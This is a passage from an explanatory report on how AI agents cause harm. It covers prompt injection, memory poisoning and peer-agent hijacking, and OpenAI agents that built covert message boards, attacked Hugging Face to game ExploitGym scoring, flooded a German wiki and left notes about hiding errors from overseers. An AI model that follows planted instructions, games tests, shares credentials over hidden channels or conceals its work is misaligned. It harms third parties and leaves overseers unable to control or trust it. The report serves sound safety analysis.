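| Lost money | 19 | An agent in a loop made 2.3 million requests to a service in one weekend | Spending without a cap |
| Deleted data or code | 65 | The PocketOS deletion | Deleting live storage |
| Stopped services or vehicles | 30 | The AWS outage involving Kiro | Deleting a live environment |
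| Silently wrong data | 23 | An agent passed off invented records as real | Saving records that nobody checks |

Deletions are the largest group, and the researchers attribute the great majority of them to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step. The individual stories fit this explanation well.

However, the study's categories add up to 218, not 188, and it doesn't say whether some cases are counted twice or whether the categories cover a wider set. Three supposedly separate incidents each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so they may be retellings of one story. The study also repeats the claim that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had restored it a month earlier. Several of its examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub.

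The 188 cases without an attacker were not necessarily mistakes. They could include agents that knowingly broke a rule and agents whose actions conflicted. One of the study's examples, an agent that invented progress reports to hide failures from its operator, is hard to describe as an honest error. Cases without an attacker make up 55% of Cyera's 344, compared with 42% of the cases of real harm that Kumar and colleagues listed. The two collections use different rules for what to include, so neither percentage can show whether most cases are mistakes.

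Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a product called Agent Guardian, and *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts it published to promote the launch. This is a reason to be wary of the headline total, which depends on many small judgements about what counts, but not to doubt that the well-documented incidents happened.

### How often agents make mistakes

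All of these sources count failures, but none counts the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate from them how often an agent errs per task. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and then a steep rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents. That rise doesn't show whether agents are getting safer or worse, because if companies use agents ten times as much and the agents become half as likely to err, the number of incidents still rises fivefold.

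Publicity also distorts the count. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while a deletion reversed in five minutes would have had none. Halamish and Tokarev think companies keep many incidents quiet, especially leaked secrets and cases where an agent widened permissions without visible harm. Some unreported cases may be worse than the famous ones, because an unnoticed wrong figure can stay in a database for years.

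Surveys don't fill the gap. The Paypers describes a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the vendor Token Security. Among organisations that reported an incident with an agent, 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. These are shares of organisations, so a firm with three agents counts as much as one with three thousand.

How much inconvenience a limit is worth depends on how often agents make destructive errors. Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000 tasks a day with permission to delete live data. The company should expect a destructive error about every 100 days if one task in 100,000 ends in one, and about every 27 years if one in ten million does. The public incidents are consistent with either rate. To tell them apart, companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents carried out with such permissions and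 how many ended in damage, preferably beside the same figures for their human engineers.

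## Second view: the agent was hijacked

An error rate would help a company plan for accidents, which affect whatever an agent can change more or less at random. It would help much less against an attacker, who looks for the most damaging action the agent is permitted to take and can try again after a failure. Security researchers therefore start from the stricter assumption that operators should treat an agent as possibly hijacked if it reads text that outsiders can influence, because an agent cannot reliably tell the material it is handling from the instructions it should follow.

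The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for, for example, a surname. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs that text. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, label outside text as data or screen for suspicious wording, but NCSC regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. An official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt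 Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing both the risk and the impact, and perhaps avoiding language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

### The confused deputy

NCSC suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company whose customers shared its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. Customers could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one customer chose the file that held Tymshare's billing records, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging output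 over the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted partly for Tymshare and partly for the customer, with some authority from each. It was confused because nothing in its request to open a file indicated whose authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. If customers must supply a capability for the output file, a customer without one for the billing records cannot make the compiler overwrite them.

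An agent is in much the same position. It holds its operator's credentials, works for a user and reads text written by strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also describes how an agent differs from the compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas an agent's decision depends on all the text it is given and may vary from one run to the next. The authority behind an agent's action may have passed through several people, agents and services. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, so the software never receives it as a separate command. The Record reports that, in the NCSC's view, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not work for language models.

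Some people use the term more broadly than others. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for an agent that uses a permission its user lacks, for example when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent that an attacker has redirected with planted text: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

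The remedy depends on the definition chosen. Checking each action against the user's own permissions would stop the salary request, just as capabilities would have protected Tymshare's bills. This check would not stop a planted email from triggering a payment if the user is a finance manager allowed to make payments.

When a task passes through several agents, there are more places for its limits to get lost. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service pays, with no way to tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

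An agent with few permissions of its own can still be useful to an attacker. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a compromised low-privilege agent that sends a forged message to a more powerful one, which accepts it as legitimate and acts on it. To assess what the weaker agent can damage, an operator would have to include what it can change through other agents.

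### Planted text in shared memory

Planted text can keep causing harm if an agent saves it. Suppose a research agent reads a web page that falsely claims a supplier has new payment arrangements, and saves a summary to the group's shared memory. A week later, a payments agent that never saw the page retrieves the summary, which looks like any other company information. The summary stays in memory even if the research agent's session has ended and the page has been taken down.

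*Prompt Infection* (2024) studied planted text that copies itself from one agent to the next. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) examines attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory, and divides them into three stages: the information must survive when the agent writes its memory, a later task must retrieve it, and the agent must then act on it. The attack can fail at any stage. For example, software that summarises incoming text may leave out the planted part, or no later question may retrieve it.

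*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured all three stages together. When the later request was related to the planted memory, the attack changed a model's general behaviour in 41% to 74% of cases and its actions as an agent in 3% to 66%. When the request was unrelated, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases. An attacker therefore has to guess what the agents will be working on, which is probably easy if the agents process invoices every day.

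The researchers also tried attacks on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts (96%). The first stage therefore works on commercial products, but they chose attacks that had already succeeded in their main tests, so 96% is not the rate for a typical attempt.

Some earlier attacks were tested under easier conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack that reportedly planted its text more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), other attacks needed direct access to the memory store, or worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

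Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. They also found that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks on memory.

One reason may be that a filter looks for obviously harmful text, and a summary may no longer contain any. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with hostility instead of planted commands. The study simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions, and each read a running summary of the discussion plus the message it was answering. A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 would have raised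 an alarm.

None of the summaries raised one, and they averaged only 0.085 even after a hostile start. The later agents' replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one, a gap of 0.140. The agents also saw the message they were replying to, so the summaries were not the only cause of the gap. When the agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097.

Wang and colleagues then tried rewriting the summaries after the agent had produced them, but a gap of 0.086 remained. Cleaning the messages before the agent summarized them reduced the gap to less than 0.001. The classifier can miss summaries that describe a bitter quarrel without repeating the insults.

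This is evidence about how influence persists in shared state, and only indirectly about hijacking. The agents had no tools, and a bad-tempered reply is very different from a fraudulent payment. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the model. The main results came from GPT-4o mini, and with Llama 3.1 8B the gap was about 0.015 before any cleaning. But the experiment gives a reason to check text before an agent condenses it into memory, rather than relying on inspecting the finished memory.

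### Requests from other agents

Planted text can also travel in a direct request from one agent to another. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared this route with two others in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They built agents that could run commands on a computer and tried to make them install a program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. They instructed the agents to work "efficiently and securely" but included no specific defences in the instructions. The latest version of the paper covers 18 models, and its figures differ from earlier versions.

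| Route | Where the agent met the instruction | Models that installed the program |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | In the user's own request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | In a document from the agent's knowledge base | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer | In a message from another agent that had read such a document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the second and third tests, the user asked an innocent question and received a correct answer, with no sign that anything else had happened. In the first test, five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway, so recognising an attack does not guarantee that an agent will refuse it.

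Lupinacci and colleagues tried six malicious prompts on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if any one worked. The 100% figure therefore means that every model failed at least once. A model that resisted five of the six prompts counts the same as one that resisted none.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their evidence is suggestive but rather thin. It comes mainly from three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama, which resisted the poisoned document but complied when a peer agent made the request. The receiving agent had also been instructed that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so its compliance may be due partly to that instruction and partly to a general trust in peers.

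Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, studied agents that take over work already in progress. They wrote 20 scenarios and recorded whether an agent carried out a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents did so 0% to 5% of the time, depending on the model. When agents inherited a record of harmful work already under way and were told only to continue, they did so 40% to 95% of the time. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers openly asked for the same harm.

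Agents that refuse a harmful request may therefore still finish a harmful job that appears to be half done. Wu and colleagues generated the records with a model modified to behave unsafely, then inserted them as the agent's own history. An agent might be less likely to act on a message that plainly came from someone else.

### Inherited memory and tools

The software that connects agents partly determines what an attacker gains by taking over one of them. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent and studied how the harm could spread. They worked mainly with OpenClaw, in which an agent can create subagents to do parts of a job.

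The first weakness the researchers found was unrestricted inheritance of memory. OpenClaw could give a new subagent a copy of everything in its parent's session, whether or not the new task required it. To show this, they told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then created a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the file, but when a message to it included "popcorn", it read the file out. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, an instruction planted in the first agent spreads in the same way to all the agents it creates, and to all the agents those create in turn.

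The second weakness was a lack of access control. By default, OpenClaw let subagents use nearly all the available tools, whatever their role. In one test, a subagent altered the computer so that a planted program started each time the user logged in, even though the subagent's initial assignment had nothing to do with running programs. This was possible because Cai and colleagues had switched on command-line access for the experiment, but they argue that nothing then limited that access to the agents that needed it.

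Copied memory also makes it harder to clean up after an attack. A subagent keeps a copy of the memory its parent had when the subagent was created. If staff later delete the planted text from the parent, the subagent still has it and may continue to act on it. In a similar case, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, but a compromised subagent then overwrote the file, which was still listed as safe. A subagent could also shut down another subagent on request, so an attacker might be able to switch off one assigned to watch for trouble.

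Cai and colleagues reproduced these weaknesses with models from five other vendors, and concluded that the framework was at fault, not any particular model. This is good evidence that changing the model would not be enough. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, did limit how far planted text could spread, because they gave subagents instructions written for their role instead of a full copy of the parent's memory. The researchers attribute this mostly to those frameworks having fewer features, so the protection might not last as they add more.

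### An exercise with live agents

Laboratory attacks usually follow a script instead of adapting as a real attacker can. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to real conditions. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a small group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory, access to a chat service and the ability to run commands.

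The clearest case of hijacking through memory involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the text, sometimes guided by Ash's objections, and eventually Ash complied in every case. It removed people from the chat server, sent unauthorised emails and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents unprompted.

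A refusal rate of one half gave no lasting protection against somebody who could keep trying, though it might look fairly reassuring in a benchmark. Inspecting Ash's memory might not have helped either, because the entry there was only a link to the harmful text, which was in a document that an outsider controlled.

In another case, an outsider posed as Ash's owner. Ash noticed the deception in a channel where the two had already been talking, but accepted the false identity in a new private channel. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the outsider reassign administrative access. The attack exploited a weak identity check more than any confusion between data and instructions. The damage was extensive because Ash had permission to change its own operating instructions.

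The agents also resisted some attacks. When a researcher tried to get one to broadcast planted instructions to other agents, it identified the attempt and refused, even when the researcher disguised the instructions or put them in an image. Shapira and colleagues warn that a different approach might have worked. They set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They also gave the agents unusually wide permissions and, against OpenClaw's security advice, let untrusted people talk to them directly.

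### From the laboratory to deployed systems

These experiments do not show how often attackers succeed against the agents that companies use. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and warns against treating a vulnerability shown in a controlled setting as a common failure in practice. Attack success rates are also not comparable across studies, because one study may count messages, another agents and another whole runs.

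Many of the studies also don't show that the group made things worse. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works on evaluation. In 21 of them, the attack could also have been tried on a single agent, but only six of those made the comparison. In 42 of the 44, the group kept the same agents throughout, whereas agents in a real system may come and go. They also found fewer direct tests of recovery than of prevention, although stopping an attack from spreading doesn't remove the copies already in memories, files and newly created agents.

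Attacks would probably succeed less often in a well-run company. Lupinacci and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, in agents with few defences. They also made sure that the agent would retrieve the poisoned text, whereas a real attacker has to get it into the right store and hope that the agent retrieves it during some task.

Persistence, though, improves an attacker's odds. If each planted email has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance that at least one will work. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, and a stream of odd emails may alert somebody. But an attacker can also learn from failures, as the researcher who kept rewriting Ash's constitution did. Security researchers therefore prefer to plan for a successful attack even when each attempt is likely to fail.

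Attackers do target agents in use. Attacks and attempted attacks make up just over half of the cases with real consequences in Kumar and colleagues' registry. That count does not show how many spread through memory shared by several agents, and the best evidence for this kind of spread still comes from experiments.

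## Third view: the agent chose a forbidden course itself

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended, argue that a capable agent will sometimes break a limit even when no attacker has hijacked it and it is not mistaken about what it is doing. The limit is in its instructions, and its working text may even mention it, but the agent goes ahead because it has found no permitted way to finish the task. The best evidence for this now comes from AI laboratories, especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

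The usual explanation starts with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring program rates each attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The scoring program often checks only the result, so an agent that reaches it in a way nobody intended gets the same reward as one that did the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a local social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. The agent got its reward, which can make similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

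### The message board in OpenAI's package cache

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. It intends each agent to work alone in most of these runs, and it switches off internet access for some tasks. The agents still need software libraries, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that stores packages and supplies them on request. Many agents shared one credential for it. They only needed to download packages, but the credential also let them save files that other agents could read. The agents used that credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw in the software.

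The agents' exchange of notes began almost by accident. On 8 May 2026, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on linked documents it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and left a file there while trying. On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database file. It considered in its working text that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this, and over time they added their own requests and replies.

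Agents soon used the board for more than requesting files. By 26 May, they had obtained internet access through Artifactory, partly with information from the board. An internal team noticed the board and the forbidden access at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board and moving through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator powers over Artifactory the day before. On 4 July the volume of their activity knocked the service out.

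After the outage, OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the shared credential from new runs and set up a fresh copy of the service, which erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. This time they wrote their messages in the names of folders, which the rebuilt service still let them create. Permission to create even an empty folder is write access, because agents can put a message in the folder's name.

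Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the main board to one agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841. Its task was to obtain a hidden answer using a specified flaw in a program, but it had concluded that the flaw could never reveal the answer. It had also noticed other agents using the same cache, so it posted a request for ideas.

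Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Other agents had started a smaller board in another part of Artifactory a few hours before PHASEONE10841 started its own, and PHASEONE10841 apparently did not know about it, so the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

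### From the board to Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. It includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, though some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

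Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected. They hoped Hugging Face had records of earlier runs that would show how the scoring worked.

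On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public web. The credentials gave write access, and the agent posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined stolen access with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to the company's code, but it never reached a release. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in.

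Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own systems on 20 July, after an alert about them. By then, agents had gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The board made an attack on this scale possible because hundreds of agents could use a credential that one of them had found. Agents also divided the work, so that some searched for credentials while others looked for flaws or assigned jobs. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. Part of the reason is that some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.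 But coordination was far from perfect, and agents sometimes interfered with each other's work.

OpenAI and its outside investigators attribute slightly different motives to the agents. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to understand the scoring, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing mark.

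The counts are more reliable than the account of motives. They come from about 1.2 million stored entries and roughly 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimate cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in those days. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it had taken part in the incident. The investigators found errors in its analysis and expect others remain. OpenAI also limited the period and the questions they could examine. David Krueger, an AI researcher, said in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that outside groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the work.

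### Whether the agents knew

Each task's instructions told the agent to use only the intended flaw. Agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it, so they had not forgotten it. The limits on attacking other companies also appeared in their working text. One agent described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", noted that the company had nothing to do with the task, and added "Yet goal solution."

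Other agents refused to join, and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical". Some objected to particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These refusals make it harder to argue that the agents could not tell what was forbidden. The text a model writes as it works is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but an agent that has just written that an action is unauthorised knows that it is.

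The agents had a false belief about how OpenAI would score them, and without it many might have stopped days earlier. But that belief explains only why they thought cheating would take so much effort. If they had known how they would be scored, they would still have cheated, but with less effort.

Pressure from other agents also mattered. One agent paused because its next step would have harmed real systems outside the test. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. No outsider had planted the message, but it had much the same effect as the peer requests in the hijacking experiments. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to settings where it had not provided that tool.

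### The German wiki

A second episode, on DSEWiki, makes it harder to argue that the agents only took an assigned exercise too far, as a sceptic could say of ExploitGym, where hacking was the task. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that DSEWiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

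TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a timed test in which agents looked up statistics. Each of the five rounds asked for a figure about the next item on a shuffled list of states or countries. The first round allowed fifteen minutes and later ones sixty seconds. Many agents worked through the same list in the same order at different speeds, so agents that were ahead could post answers for those behind. One posted a figure for Nevada, and another that received the question twenty minutes later answered at once.

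OpenAI had tried to give these agents read-only access to the web by allowing only the kind of request that, on almost every website, can fetch pages but not change them. But DSEWiki runs on software from the early 2000s that accepted edits through this kind of request, so agents with supposedly read-only access could edit its pages. A limit on writing that relies on other people's websites following a convention fails on any site that doesn't.

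The agents began leaving test edits on German-language wikis on 11 May and made their first successful write on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). The volume jumped on 16 June to roughly 13,000 edits in a week, and activity largely stopped on 22 June. Published totals vary. The four researchers who uncovered the episode documented roughly 18,000 posts, while SiliconANGLE gives about 17,000 for DSEWiki itself. The first Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, gave more than 15,000. The researchers' total is the best to use because they published their raw files.

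A human moderator noticed the unwanted edits on 2 June. At the peak, he deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, and some agents took steps to keep their pages up for longer. He restored the front page nine times. The activity stopped the day after addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs, and he spent five more weeks cleaning up. The damage was small compared with the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it fell on someone with no connection to OpenAI, who could limit its agents only by deleting their work.

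OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the researchers published, though Reuters reported that its officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company classed the incident as misalignment and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

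The researchers think these agents were probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. They had web access by design and never mentioned Artifactory. More cases followed within days. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones.

### Notes for later agents

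On 17 September OpenAI released a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with its first six reports, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Four of the reports concern notes or files that agents left for themselves or for others.

Two of the four are about notes an agent wrote to its later self. During training, an unreleased version of OpenAI's model Astra wrote notes that it should feel no obligation to be subservient and should disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI counted 27 cases and called this relatively infrequent. GPT-5.6 Sol, also during training, left notes about hiding errors or misbehaviour from the person overseeing it, including the advice "Be transparent only if asked". OpenAI said this happened many times.

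Notes like these are hard to prevent by restricting permissions, because an agent on a long task has to record what it has done and what remains. Like planted memories, they can also outlast the session that produced them, so an agent that resumes the work may start by reading a recommendation to conceal.

The third report describes agents using Artifactory as a board to exchange progress and ask for help. One agent read there that others had found the same task impossible, and concluded from this that its own answer was probably incomplete. It may well have been right, but it reached that conclusion through a channel OpenAI did not intend, in a run where OpenAI wanted independent answers.

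In the fourth case, the agents had instructions to use only files on their own computers. They could not open one another's files, so they uploaded their own to public websites, where anyone could access them. Whether this did harm depends on what the files contained, but uploading a customer database this way would be a serious leak.

Models other than OpenAI's have behaved similarly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behavior in its cybersecurity tests, according to the law firm Steptoe. Across separate runs, most of them using Anthropic's model Mythos 5, agents left instructions and files in a public GitHub repository, and later agents used them.

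### Any shared store can carry messages

An unsanctioned channel is a store that agents use to pass messages although nobody intended it for that. Any store that one agent can write to and another can read can become one, including a package cache, a wiki or a code repository. The agents do not need to run at the same time, share a task or know beforehand that the others exist.

In OpenAI's review of its training runs, such a channel typically starts when an agent saves a note in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to test whether saving works. A second agent finds the note, infers that other agents are present, and leaves a message. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

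Communication between agents is not harmful in itself, and many multi-agent systems depend on it, but an unsanctioned channel lets agents combine permissions that were meant to stay separate. Suppose a company runs fifty agents in fifty sandboxes that share only a package cache. Each agent's own credentials are meant to limit what it can damage. If the agents can write to the cache, one that holds a powerful credential can pass it to the other forty-nine, and the company has to plan for what all fifty could do together.

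This case gives plenty of support to engineers who think that most rogue agents are simply over-permissioned. The agents needed Artifactory for downloads, but there was no good reason to let them save anything that other agents could read. A truly read-only cache, or a separate copy for each agent, would have prevented the first board without any change to the model. OpenAI now lists stronger isolation between runs among its remedies.

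That answer is right about the first board but incomplete about what followed. By late June the agents had found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and made themselves its administrators, so the permissions OpenAI had assigned no longer limited them there. A write restriction depends on the software that enforces it, and an agent looking for a way around the restriction will test that software, which an honest but clumsy agent rarely does. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be considered fully reliable, and that each needs to be backed by others that don't fail for the same reason.

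Jack Clark (2026) argues in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*, that more capable agents will increasingly create their own means of communication, which could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals together. The incidents of 2026 support the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, though some agents did drop their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group.

### Limits of the evidence

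All the main cases come from laboratory training runs and tests, where the usual safeguards were weaker or absent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without the safety instructions, action reviews and cybersecurity filters that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked outside systems during ExploitGym and found that adding the product's software and instructions could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but a large effect is plausible.

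A hundredfold drop would prevent most such incidents, though perhaps not all. A single request for help started the main board, and most of the agents on it when the attack began took part. The number of agents that misbehave may therefore depend more on whether the others can read what the first one wrote than on how rarely an agent makes the first move.

The model behind most of the attack was also unusual. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. Still, the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI has also described a model trained for persistence that tried to get past the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI found the problem during a limited, monitored deployment and paused access in response.

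The agents also showed no general hostility to OpenAI. They were trying to pass a test, and the deception discussed in their working text in the Hugging Face incident was nearly always aimed at the automated scoring rather than a person. Some of the notes in the September reports are more worrying because they concerned hiding things from a human overseer.

The behaviour also depended heavily on circumstances. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and only a few per cent joined the board, mostly those with tasks that no model had solved. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for a workaround. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which may remove much of the pressure to find one. But operators outside a laboratory also give agents impossible tasks without realising it, for example by asking for a deleted file or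 a fix that needs access the agent lacks. Nobody has published how often agents in ordinary use respond to such a task by breaking a rule they know about.

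## Fourth view: the agents got in each other's way

Agents can also do damage by interfering with each other, even when none of them makes a mistake, obeys an attacker or breaks a rule. Database engineers have long known that two programs can each work correctly and still leave a shared record wrong, and researchers who study groups of agents now find the same problem on a larger scale. On this view, an operator should ask who else can write to the same data before looking for a fault in any one agent.

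### Lost updates

The simplest case, which engineers call a lost update, erased the sale in the lamp shop. Suppose both of the shop's agents now take orders for its ten lamps. To record a sale, an agent reads the stock level, subtracts the number sold and writes the result back.

| Step | Stock on record | Lamps left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent reads 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The second agent reads 10 | 10 | 10 |
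| The first agent sells 3 and writes 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The second agent sells 4 and writes 6 | 6 | 3 |

The record should show three. The second agent's write erased the first agent's sale because it calculated six from an outdated number. The shop can now accept orders for three lamps it doesn't have. If the second agent had read the record after the first wrote to it, it would have read seven and written three. The same two agents can therefore keep correct records for weeks before their updates overlap, and testing either agent alone will never reveal the problem.

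There are several well-known fixes. An agent can tell the database to subtract four from the current stock instead of telling it to set the stock to six. The database can lock the record so that the second agent has to wait for the first to finish. Or it can give each record a version number and refuse any write based on an old version, which forces the second agent to read the record again.

Agents probably make lost updates more common. A conventional program often reads and writes within milliseconds, while an agent may read a file, work on it for twenty minutes and save a version based on text that went out of date after the first minute. Ordinary files and notes often have no version check to catch this. The number of pairs of agents that can collide also grows quickly with the size of the group, from one pair among two agents to 45 among ten and 3,160 among eighty.

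A version check can't determine what a record should contain, though. If two agents have instructions to write different values to the same record, they can take turns reading the latest version and overwriting it indefinitely.

### Three agents told to rewrite one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of conflict, inspired by something the company had seen in real use. One machine held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server, written in Python. Anthropic started three copies of the same model on three other machines and told each to migrate the backend to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

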